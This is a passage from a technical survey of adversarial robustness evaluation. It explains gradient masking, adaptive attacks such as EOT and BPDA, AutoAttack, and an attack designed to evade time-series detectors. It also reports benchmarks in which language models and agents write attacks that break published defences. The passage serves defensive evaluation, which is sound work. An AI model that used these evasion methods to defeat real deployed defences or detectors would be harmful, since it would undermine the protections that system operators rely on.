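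Silent success is a bug in the attack code rather than a property of the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries. A time-series evaluation that used an affected version would have had the same bug.

The indicators were tested on seven image defences, using 100 test images for each. At least one indicator fired for every original evaluation. Repairing the attacks reduced the defences' accuracies from between 32% and 95% to between 0% and 9%. No indicator fired for sound PGD attacks on an undefended network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

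One of the seven defences was an ensemble that its developers had tested with only ten PGD steps. The warning for incomplete optimisation appeared for every image, and the unbounded attack failed on 3 of the 10 images tried. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%, so the small number of steps was enough to explain both warnings.

The check without a limit also flagged six more recent robust image models. Pintor and colleagues attacked them with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images for every model. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable, but three of the six defences also appear in Gomes's study, where ordinary PGD without a limit reduced the accuracy of all three to 0%. If the two studies used the same trained networks, the failures were caused by the AutoPGD attack rather than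 by masking so severe that gradients cannot be followed.

Pintor and colleagues also tested the indicators on a convolutional network trained to classify spectrograms of the spoken words "up", "down", "left" and "right". A spectrogram shows how the strength of each frequency changes over time. PGD reduced the network's accuracy from 99% to 0%, and no indicator fired. The indicators needed no changes for audio, but the network had no defence, so the experiment does not show whether they would detect masking in a sequence classifier.

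### Measuring how far the gradient misleads

Gomes proposes several numerical measures of masking and recommends two. FGSM-PGD cosine similarity compares the direction of the change made by FGSM with that made by a ten-step PGD attack. It is 1 when the directions match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If both attacks move every point by the full budget, it equals the share of points they move the same way minus the share they move opposite ways. For example, if they agree at 129 points of a 150-point series and disagree at 21, the similarity is $(129 - 21)/150 = 0.72$.

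PGD collinearity makes the same comparison between successive steps of one PGD attack and averages the results. A low value means the attack kept changing direction.

| CIFAR-10 network, budget 8/255 | FGSM-PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% |
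| Feature Scatter | 0.48 | 0.31 | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% |
| Undefended, 100 epochs | 0.06 | 0.04 | 43.0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the networks in the study, low values of both measures tended to go with a large gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack. Both measures also take much less computation than AutoAttack. The size of the gradient and the error of a straight-line approximation to the network's scores were useful too. The least useful measure compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the decision boundary. It gave 0.79 for the network trained on FGSM examples and 0.81 for one trained on PGD examples with the same budget, although only the PGD-trained network was robust.

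The undefended network scores as low as the masked one, so a low score doesn't show that a defence caused the problem. Gomes recommends comparing each score with that of a robust network of the same design, which a time-series evaluator would first have to train. PGD is also an imperfect reference, because it missed many of the examples that AutoAttack found on Feature Scatter. A similarity of 0.48 may therefore partly mean that FGSM and PGD failed in the same way.

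A plot of the loss can help identify the cause. Pintor and colleagues plot the loss as the height of a surface. One axis runs from the attack's starting point to the point it returned, and the other follows a second direction. A smooth slope that continues past the returned point suggests that the attack needs more steps. A flat surface suggests that the gradient has vanished, and a jagged one suggests that the gradient changes too abruptly to be useful.

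Kulkarni and Weng cite a jagged loss surface as evidence that the k-Winners-Take-All defence relies on gradient masking. This defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a small change to the input can alter which ones it keeps. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed the weakness by estimating a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small changes to the input. Their attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

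A two-dimensional plot can also mislead, because it covers only two of the 150 directions in a GunPoint series and the surface may be jagged in others. A flat loss is ambiguous, as with the two linear classifiers that both had a margin of 150. Plotting the margin instead of the loss would distinguish them.

### Planting an adversarial example

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack missed one. The binarisation test, introduced in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), rules out the first explanation by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists.

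For each test input, the evaluator draws random altered versions, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit. The evaluator then keeps the network's other layers fixed and trains a new last layer to put the inner versions in one class and the outer versions in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every outer version is an adversarial example for the new model. If not, the evaluator skips that input. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones, since very large or small scores can make an attack fail.

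The evaluator then runs the original attack on the new model. Zimmermann and colleagues require it to succeed on at least 95% of inputs. They also run a random attack with about the same number of tries, because the test is too easy if random guessing can pass it. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the outer versions. For one defence, the harder test lowered the scores of two weak attacks, which had left the defence with robust accuracies of 32.3% and 8.2%. A stronger attack, which had reduced accuracy to 0.7%, still scored perfectly.

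Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 image defences, and 11 failed. For one defence, the attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of inputs. The evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score on the test, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

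The other two evaluations passed despite being flawed. One attacked the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes, as may have happened with DiatomSizeReduction. The test cannot detect this, because the new model labels every original input correctly. In the other case, the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they greatly reduced the real defences' accuracy. Failing the test therefore means a stronger attack may exist, but it does not invalidate the adversarial examples already found.

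The test should suit ROCKET and most time-series networks, since their last layer is linear. It could show whether a PGD attack that gets no gradient from half of ROCKET's features is strong enough. 1-NN DTW would need a different version of the test, since the new classifier has to work the same way as the old one. An evaluator could store the inner versions as training examples of one class and the outer versions as examples of the other. Each outer version would then have a DTW distance of zero to its stored copy, so the adversarial examples would exist here too.

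## How is an attack adapted to a defence?

When the warning signs of masking appear, the evaluator needs an attack built for that defence. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it is designed after the defence is fully specified, and only the threat model may restrict it. If the defence later changes, the evaluator needs a new attack. When a defence makes random choices, the attacker knows their probabilities but not their outcomes.

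Suppose a GunPoint classifier is defended in three steps. It sets each of the 150 points in a series to zero with probability 0.3, rounds the remaining values to one decimal place, and passes the result to three networks, which decide the label by majority vote. PGD fails against this defence because rounding and voting both have zero gradient almost everywhere. A successful attack has to handle the random masking, the rounding and the vote separately.

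### Finding the part that does the work

Tramèr and colleagues start by reading the defence's paper and source code and listing reasons the defence might still be vulnerable. They then try an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent. They add complications only if that fails, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed.

A complicated defence often depends on one or two of its components. One image defence passed each input through several random encoder-decoder models, combined four loss terms into a score for each class, and rejected inputs with unusual scores. Its developers attacked the whole defence at once and failed even with large changes to the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms strongly affected the scores. They attacked that term, imitated the class scores of clean images to avoid rejection, and reduced accuracy to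 1%.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a component that the attack could easily include. Another defence compressed each image by keeping only its largest frequency coefficients, and its developers had not tried attacking through the compression. When Tramèr and colleagues did, they had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the classifier, compared with 15 for an undefended network in earlier work. An attack on a time-series pipeline should likewise differentiate through the normalisation step.

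The vote is the easiest part of the GunPoint defence for an attacker to replace. The attacker can average the three networks' probabilities instead, which gives a smooth function that usually agrees with the vote. Tramèr and colleagues used this method against an ensemble of three networks with different numerical precisions. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, although its developers had reported 13.5% at a budget of 0.1. But the average and the vote can disagree. If the networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average favours the wrong class while the vote is still correct. The attacker therefore has to check every result on the real defence.

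### Choosing a loss that measures failure

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The usual cross-entropy loss does not have this property when there are more than two classes. Suppose an attack has found two altered versions of a series, and the correct class comes first in each list of probabilities:

| Version | Probabilities | Label | Cross-entropy | Margin loss |
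|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | Correct | 0.92 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.45, 0.54, 0.01 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.18 |

An attack that keeps the version with the highest cross-entropy returns A and fails, although it had already found B. The margin loss avoids this. It uses the raw class scores $z_j$, which the network computes before the softmax, and subtracts the score of the correct class $y$ from that of its strongest rival:

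$$L(x) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x) - z_y(x)$$

This loss is positive exactly when the classifier gets the label wrong. It also doesn't saturate, and for the linear classifier with a margin of 150, its gradient is $-w$. Of the wrong classes, the loss counts only the one with the highest score, so changes to the scores of classes far behind it don't misdirect the attack the way they did with defensive distillation.

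An attacker can also run a separate attack towards each wrong class and keep the best result, because the wrong class that scores highest at the start may not be the easiest to reach. This helped against a defence that gave each class its own detector of adversarial examples. The developers' attack tried to fool every detector at once, but only the detector for the predicted class can reject the input. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one class and its detector at a time, and accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

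An attack on a network trained with an unusual loss should probably use that loss too. One defence assigned a fixed target vector to each class and predicted the class whose vector was nearest to the network's output. Attacking those distances directly, instead of a softmax loss computed from them, reduced accuracy to under 0.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

A small mistake in the loss can weaken an attack, as happened with one speech defence. The defence transcribes the first part of a recording separately and flags the recording if the result doesn't match the start of the full transcript. Its developers tried to make both transcripts match a chosen sentence, but often failed even with no limit on the change, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error. Their most important correction was to the target text for the shortened recording. If that recording currently yields 20 characters,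 the loss should compare them with the first 20 characters of the chosen sentence, rather than with the start of the current full transcript, which may be wrong at any stage of the attack. With this and other corrections, the attack always succeeded. Its largest change to each recording had a median size of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 without the defence.

### Averaging over random choices

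Expectation over transformation (EOT) began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world, where the camera angle and lighting are unpredictable. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) optimised the average result over many simulated views instead of the result for a single view. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, and an image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The same method works against a defence that adds randomness.

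For the GunPoint defence, let $m$ be a mask of 150 ones and zeros, and let $m \odot x$ be the series $x$ with each point multiplied by its entry in the mask. Leaving the rounding aside for now, the attacker wants to increase the expected loss

$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[L(m \odot x)\big] = \sum_m P(m)\, L(m \odot x).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and by the chain rule each term picks up a factor of $m$:

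$$\nabla \bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\, m \odot \nabla L(m \odot x)\,\big]$$

On the right, $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to the masked series. There are $2^{150}$ possible masks, so the attacker draws $n$ at random, averages their gradients, and uses the average for one PGD step. The attacker draws new masks for each step because an attack on a fixed set can overfit to it, as happened with random resizing.

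The factor $m$ sets the gradient to zero at every masked point. With a single mask, a sign-based attack would leave about 45 of the 150 points unchanged. With ten masks, the chance that a given point is masked every time is about six in a million.

A larger problem is that the gradient at an unmasked point depends on which other points the mask removed. Suppose this gradient is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of $n$ draws has the same mean but a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

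| Draws averaged | Chance of the right sign | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 400 | 98% | 95% |

The last column assumes a linear classifier with equal weights. If a point moves the right way 54% of the time and the wrong way 46%, the net effect is 8% of what an attacker with the true gradient would achieve. FGSM with a single draw would therefore do little better than random noise, so the defence would look robust.

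PGD does some averaging over masks because it draws a new one at every step. With 400 small steps and one draw per step, a point's net movement is in the right direction about 95% of the time, if clipping doesn't interfere. This averaging fails with a few large steps, because the point soon reaches the edge of the budget and then moves back and forth.

Averaging requires a lot of computation. PGD with 100 steps and 100 draws per step needs 10,000 gradients for every series. But Athalye and colleagues argue that a threat model should not artificially limit the attacker's computing power, since making attacks ten times slower does not make a defence more robust. Attacks also often need less computation than this. One defence randomly switched off neurons, and its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws at each of many steps reduced its accuracy to 0% at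 a budget of 0.031.

What the attacker averages also matters. A defence called Mixup Inference blends each input with other randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Its developers ran several attacks that ignored the blending and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, but this worked no better than the ordinary attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over random blends at each step. This reduced the accuracy of the defence's strongest version from 57% to 43.9%, about the same as the 42.5% of the adversarially trained network without blending.

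The final label is random too, so the evaluator needs a rule for when an attack has succeeded. For two of the randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues also tried a strict rule that counted an attack as successful only if all ten runs gave the wrong label. A series that the defence mislabels 80% of the time would meet this rule only about 11% of the time. Even under this rule, accuracy fell below 10% on one defence and to 0.0% on the other.

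### Replacing a step that has no slope

Rounding needs a different repair. Let $r(x)$ be the rounded series. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(r(x)) = J_r(x)^{\top}\, \nabla L(r(x)),$$

where $J_r$ is the matrix of slopes of the rounding step. All of these slopes are zero wherever they exist, so the whole gradient is zero. But rounding to one decimal place never moves a value by more than 0.05, so $r(x) \approx x$, and over a distance of several tenths the rounded value rises about as much as the original. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) therefore replaces $J_r$ with the matrix of slopes of the function that leaves its input unchanged, which is the identity matrix:

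$$\nabla_x L(r(x)) \approx \nabla L(r(x))$$

The attacker rounds the series as usual, computes the network's gradient at the rounded series, and applies that gradient to the original series as if the rounding had not happened.

For example, when inputs to the four-point linear classifier $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ are first rounded to one decimal place, the input $(0.5, -0.2, 0.1, -0.4)$ and its score of 0.9 stay the same, but the true gradient becomes zero and FGSM fails. BPDA restores the gradient signs $(-, +, -, -)$. One step with a budget of 0.2 then gives $(0.3, 0.0, -0.1, -0.6)$, which rounding also leaves unchanged, and the score falls to −0.1.

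Rounding to the nearest 0.5 would protect this particular series. The series becomes $(0.5, 0, 0, -0.5)$ with a score of 0.5, and no change of up to 0.2 per point can lower that score. BPDA fails here because no such change exists. Series with values near a rounding threshold would be less protected. For example, 0.26 rounds up to 0.5 and 0.24 rounds down to 0, so a change of 0.02 in the series becomes a change of 0.5 in the network's input.

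For steps that do not roughly preserve their input, the attacker chooses another smooth stand-in. One such step is ROCKET's proportion of positive responses, which counts each response $r$ as 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The attacker can replace this jump with a sigmoid such as $\sigma(r/0.05)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For the responses $(0.05, 0.02, -0.30, 0.04)$, the slopes of the smoothed proportion are about 0.98, 1.20, 0.01 and 1.07, so the attack focuses on the three responses just above zero and largely ignores the one far below it. Almost all the slopes vanish again if the curve is too steep, but with too shallow a curve the attacker wastes effort on responses that cannot cross zero.

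The stand-in belongs only in the gradient calculation. An attacker who also uses it in the forward calculation is optimising against a different model. Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. Even when the stand-in is used correctly, each step is slightly inaccurate, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

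Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as a last resort. A moving-average filter, for example, has an exact gradient, and replacing that gradient with the identity's would weaken the attack. Using the approximate gradient, the attacker might move neighbouring points in opposite directions, and the filter would then cancel most of the change.

For the GunPoint defence, the attacker can combine the repairs. With $L$ now standing for a loss on the three networks' averaged output, the gradient for each PGD step is

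$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \odot \nabla L\big(r(m_i \odot x)\big).$$

ME-Net, an image defence with a similar structure, randomly discards pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers attacked it using BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the random choice of pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues did both, accuracy fell to 15% at a budget of 8/255. The attack did no better when they removed the preprocessing altogether. This suggests that the remaining 15% comes from the trained network, which may be somewhat robust, rather than from preprocessing that still blocked the attack.

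### Making sure the optimiser works

A good loss and a usable gradient are not enough if the attack stops too early. The ensemble defence that Pintor and colleagues flagged is an example. Its developers had used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which is barely enough to cross the budget once in a straight line. Tramèr and colleagues kept the budget of 0.01 and improved the attack one change at a time:

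| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 0% |

Only the last row of this sequence is specific to the defence, and even there Tramèr and colleagues used an existing attack. Most of the defence's original accuracy came from poor attack settings. A sensible evaluator keeps increasing the steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, and then tries a different kind of optimiser. Black-box attacks are useful here even for an attacker with full access to the model, because they sometimes make progress on a loss that is hard to differentiate.

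### Attacking a substitute model

An attacker can also avoid the missing gradient by attacking a substitute, or surrogate, model. Karim and colleagues attacked a student network that imitated 1-NN DTW. They split each UCR test set into two halves with the same class balance, trained the student and the attack on one half, and kept the other for evaluation. In the white-box version, the student learned from the true labels as well as the target's predictions.

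The network that alters each series also receives the gradient of the student's probability for a chosen wrong class. Its training loss has two parts:

$$\beta \cdot (\text{distance from the original series}) + (\text{distance from the desired output})$$

The desired output moves the chosen class to the top and keeps the student's ranking of the other classes, which is meant to avoid unnecessary distortion. With a larger $\beta$, the changes to the input are smaller but fewer attacks succeed.

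A transfer attack like this is a weak test of robustness. The student gives the same labels as the target on most of its training series, but its class boundaries can still differ, and an adversarial example may depend on where the boundary is. In the 2019 UCR experiments, BIM lost some of its effect even when transferred between two neural networks trained on the same data. A successful transfer is still a real adversarial example, so Karim and colleagues' finding that 1-NN DTW is vulnerable stands. This limitation matters more when a defender uses a failed transfer attack as evidence of robustness.

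A white-box attacker doesn't need a student, because the DTW distances have usable slopes even though the label does not. Let $W$ be the best alignment between a series $x$ and a training series $c$, written as a list of matched pairs $(i, j)$. The squared DTW distance and its slope at point $i$ are

$$D(x, c) = \sum_{(i,j) \in W} (x_i - c_j)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i} = 2\sum_{j:\,(i,j) \in W} (x_i - c_j).$$

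If $x_i = 0.4$ and the alignment matches it with two points whose values are 0.1 and 0.2, the slope is $2(0.3 + 0.2) = 1.0$. The formula is exact wherever there is a single best alignment. A white-box attacker can use PGD to increase

$$L(x) = \min_{c \,\in\, \text{correct class}} D(x, c) \;-\; \min_{c \,\in\, \text{other classes}} D(x, c),$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier chooses the wrong label. This attack enforces a fixed budget, so it would be a better basis for a robust-accuracy figure.

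### What adaptive attacks did to image defences

The two best-known collections of adaptive attacks both come from work on images. In choosing their nine defences from ICLR 2018, Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Besides thermometer encoding, random resizing and PixelDefend, the nine included these six:

| Defence | Main attack | Accuracy under attack |
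|---|---|---|
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | EOT, BPDA or both | 0% |
| Random switching-off of neurons | EOT | 0% |
| Detection from distances to neighbouring inputs | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Defense-GAN, which rebuilds the image with a generative model | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | PGD and similar attacks | 47% |
| Adversarial training in stages | PGD and similar attacks | 15% |

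The figures can't be used to rank the defences because the datasets and budgets differ. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for the last two defences, which did not rely on masked gradients. They only partly defeated Defense-GAN. In theory, an attacker can search directly among the images that the generative model produces, since a perfect rebuilding step would leave them unchanged. The real step was imperfect and altered them, which spoiled that attack, and BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time.

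According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the thirteen papers had included an adaptive attack, often one copied from earlier work on a different defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

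Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they evaluated, but this is not a failure rate for defences in general, because they picked papers that illustrated different ideas. They say they did not choose which evaluations to present by how the attacks turned out. "Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell well below the published figure, though not always to zero. The result is still strong evidence that a defender's own adaptive attack can be much too weak, especially since Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known methods.

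Several of the thirteen defences had seemed stronger when combined with adversarial training, but the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone. If masked gradients stop the training attack from finding strong adversarial examples, the network never learns to resist such examples. Defenders who combine another method with adversarial training should therefore report adversarial training alone as a baseline.

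### Can a standard set of attacks do the job?

Designing a new attack for every defence is slow, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack as a standard test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of AutoPGD, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss on raw scores. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search. The settings are the same for every model, and an input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Some models defeat one or more of the attacks, but at least one always worked well in their tests.

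This removes many common mistakes, such as using too few steps, and makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) built a public ranking of image defences on AutoAttack, with more than 120 evaluations. But the ranking accepts only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation loop on each input. The invented GunPoint defence would break the first two rules. *RobustBench* argues that defences outside these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, and plans to relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such defences appears.

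Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defence, because for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences they evaluated, and on two of those it succeeded only partly where their own attacks succeeded completely. It also cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial inputs. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Kulkarni and Weng's defence lost its apparent gain once they added other attacks to AutoAttack.

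The disagreement is partly about what the standard test is for. *RobustBench* adds results from outside adaptive attacks and flags evaluations that may be unreliable. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench ranking lists the best known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, and proposes choosing the attacks automatically instead of using a fixed set of four. When other attacks supplement it, AutoAttack sets a minimum level of effort, and evaluators don't have to treat its figure as final.

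*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect at the usual budget and that other attacks do better against a simple defence. The second point supports running more attacks. The first seems less relevant to robust accuracy, which depends on whether any change within the budget fools the classifier, however easy that change is to detect. It is more an argument that the budget poorly describes what a real attacker could do undetected.

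AutoAttack also has to be adapted for time series. Its loss on raw scores divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores, so the loss is undefined for two-class problems such as GunPoint. Square Attack changes square patches of an image, so a version for time series would have to change intervals of time.

A defender can never be certain of having tried hard enough, because a single working attack is enough to break the defence. The evidence is much stronger, though, when extra steps, restarts and random draws no longer lower accuracy, different kinds of attack give similar figures, and the defence passes the tests for masking. If possible, the evaluator should also remove the suspicious component and attack again, as Tramèr and colleagues did with ME-Net. It helps if the evaluator is not the defender, who has little incentive to look for a better attack when one performs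 poorly.

### Attacks written by AI systems

Adaptive attacks might take less human effort if AI systems could design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can do this, using 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The model receives a defence's code, writes and runs its own programs, and has to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within a fixed budget. The attack succeeds if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

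The system works through four tasks in order. It gets the defended classifier running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM to check that the gradient is useful, and extends the attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on the published defences, completing these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 respectively.

Many attempts failed before the model got as far as designing an attack. Researchers' code is often old and badly documented, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow. Other failures were more closely related to gradient masking. In one case, the model replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient that added up the input pixels. This had the form of BPDA, but the substitute was unrelated to the step it replaced. When the gradient existed but pointed in an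 unhelpful direction, the model never found the right fix.

A later version of the study reports better results. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give these success rates:

| System | Simplified defences | Published defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of systems | 87% | 37% |

The two single models perform almost equally on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the published ones. Success on simplified defences therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a system handles real code. Carlini and colleagues also warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't disprove the original paper, since some of the implementations may be simplified or badly tuned.

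Carlini and Tramèr, two of the researchers behind the benchmark, wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The 37% success rate suggests, but does not prove, that a good part of the work can be. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and proposes such automated research as the minimum standard for testing a defence. Those agents were improving a general attack, which is a somewhat different task from finding the flaw in an unfamiliar defence. Neither study includes a time-series classifier, but the models and datasets in that field are smaller, so this kind of test should need comparatively little compute.

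## Do detectors of adversarial time series survive attacks designed to evade them?

A detector examines each incoming series and rejects those that look tampered with, so an attacker has to fool the classifier and get past the detector with the same series. The detector doesn't change the classifier, so a defender can add one to a network already in use without retraining it. However, a detector also rejects some clean series, and robust accuracy does not measure these rejections.

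### Two statistics that react to noise

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks In Time-Series Data* (Abdu-Aguye, Makihara and colleagues, 2020) seems to have introduced the first detector of adversarial attacks on time-series classifiers, designed to detect FGSM and BIM. The detector computes two statistics from the study of chaotic signals and passes them to a one-class support vector machine. It learns a boundary around clean series and classifies anything outside it as adversarial, so training requires no adversarial examples.

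Sample entropy measures how often patterns in a series repeat. Take all pairs of windows of $w$ consecutive points, and let $B$ be the number of pairs whose values differ by less than a tolerance $r$ at every position. Let $A$ be the same count for windows of $w+1$ points. The sample entropy is

$$SE(w, r) = -\log\frac{A}{B}.$$

In a smooth series, two stretches that match for three points usually match at the fourth, so $A$ is close to $B$ and the entropy is close to zero. The usual tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.2 in a series with a standard deviation of one. An attack with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can widen the gap between two matching points by that much if it moves one up and the other down, so many pairs of stretches no longer match at the fourth point.

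Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far a series strays from its local trend. It subtracts the mean, replaces each value with the running total up to that point, $\tilde{x}_t$, and cuts the result into windows of length $w$. It then fits a straight line $\hat{x}_t$ in each window and takes the typical size of what is left over:

$$F(w) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tilde{x}_t - \hat{x}_t\big)^2}$$

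Where the original series is flat, the running total is a straight line, so a line fitted to it leaves no residual and $F(5)$ is zero. If an attack adds $+0.1, -0.1, +0.1, -0.1, +0.1$ to five such points, the running total zigzags and $F(5)$ rises to about 0.05.

The detector reached 97% accuracy on some datasets, according to *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers* (Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, 2023), a later paper by one of the same researchers. The results cover only 72 of the 85 datasets because the statistics took unusable values on the other 13. This may be because sample entropy is undefined when no windows match. The attacker in these tests did not know about the detector.

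The one-class model was also set to treat about a tenth of the clean training series as outliers. If it rejected the same share of clean series in deployment, and one incoming series in a thousand were adversarial, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

### The trend-adaptive interval attack

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, designed an attack to evade detection by the two statistics. They first looked at why BIM is so easy to detect. On one 128-point series, BIM raised the sample entropy from 0.08 to 0.30. If the logarithm is natural, this means that before the attack, 92% of matching pairs of windows still matched when extended by one point, compared with 74% after it. The distortion was most visible where the original series was nearly flat.

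BIM also changed far more points than necessary. Kim and colleagues could undo about half of its changes to this series without restoring the correct label. SparseFool, an attack that changes as few points as possible, made the network misclassify the series by altering only four. The detector still flagged the altered series, because SparseFool does not limit the size of each change and its four large jumps disturbed the fluctuation statistic.

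The trend-adaptive interval attack (TIA) therefore makes small changes in flat regions and leaves most of the series alone. It first measures the local standard deviation $\sigma_t$ over five points and scales the budget to it:

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}}\,\varepsilon$$

If the liveliest stretch has a standard deviation of 0.8 and a flat one has 0.04, a budget of 0.1 becomes a cap of 0.1 in the first and 0.005 in the second. These caps are not strict limits. The attack enforces them with a penalty, and raises

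$$J(x+\delta, y) \;-\; c\sum_t \big|\,|\delta_t| - \varepsilon_t\,\big|$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the series, $J$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $c$ is a weight that Kim and colleagues tuned for each model. Each of the attack's 20 steps then works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the altered series. The penalty applies only if the label is already wrong, so the attack looks for any adversarial example first and makes it less conspicuous afterwards.
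2. Compute the gradient of the objective and add it up over windows of five points.
3. Select the intervals where this sum exceeds a threshold. If the attack has not succeeded after half the steps, lower the threshold so that more intervals qualify.
4. Take a signed gradient step in the selected intervals and set the change to zero everywhere else.

On the 128-point series, TIA fooled the network by changing five neighbouring points. Both statistics stayed at their original value of 0.08, and the attack took about as long as BIM.

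Two details of the published formulas look odd. The penalty also applies to changes smaller than the cap, although the text says it applies only to larger ones. The window sums add signed gradients, so the attack would skip a stretch where the gradient is strongly negative, even though lowering the series there would strengthen the attack. If the code follows the formulas, a corrected attack might do better.

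### How much the result proves

Kim and colleagues tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and an LSTM at a budget of 0.1. Unlike the 2020 original, their detector uses both statistics at four window sizes and is an ordinary support vector machine trained on clean and adversarial series, which should make it stronger against known attacks. The detection rates in the top row come from detectors trained on one attack each, and the success rates below it come from a detector trained on examples from all three attacks.

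| | FGSM | BIM | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, mean (chance is 0.50) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Success against the defended fully connected network | 6% | 7% | 41% |
| Success against the defended convolutional network | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| Success against the defended LSTM | 6% | 15% | 44% |

Training the detector on TIA examples favours the defence, because a defender would rarely know the attack in advance. Even so, TIA succeeded on about half of the series on the convolutional network. Most of its advantage over BIM in evading detection comes from changing fewer points. On the same network, adding only interval selection to BIM lowered the detection rate from 0.81 to 0.65, adding only the penalty lowered it to 0.69, and adding both lowered it to 0.64.

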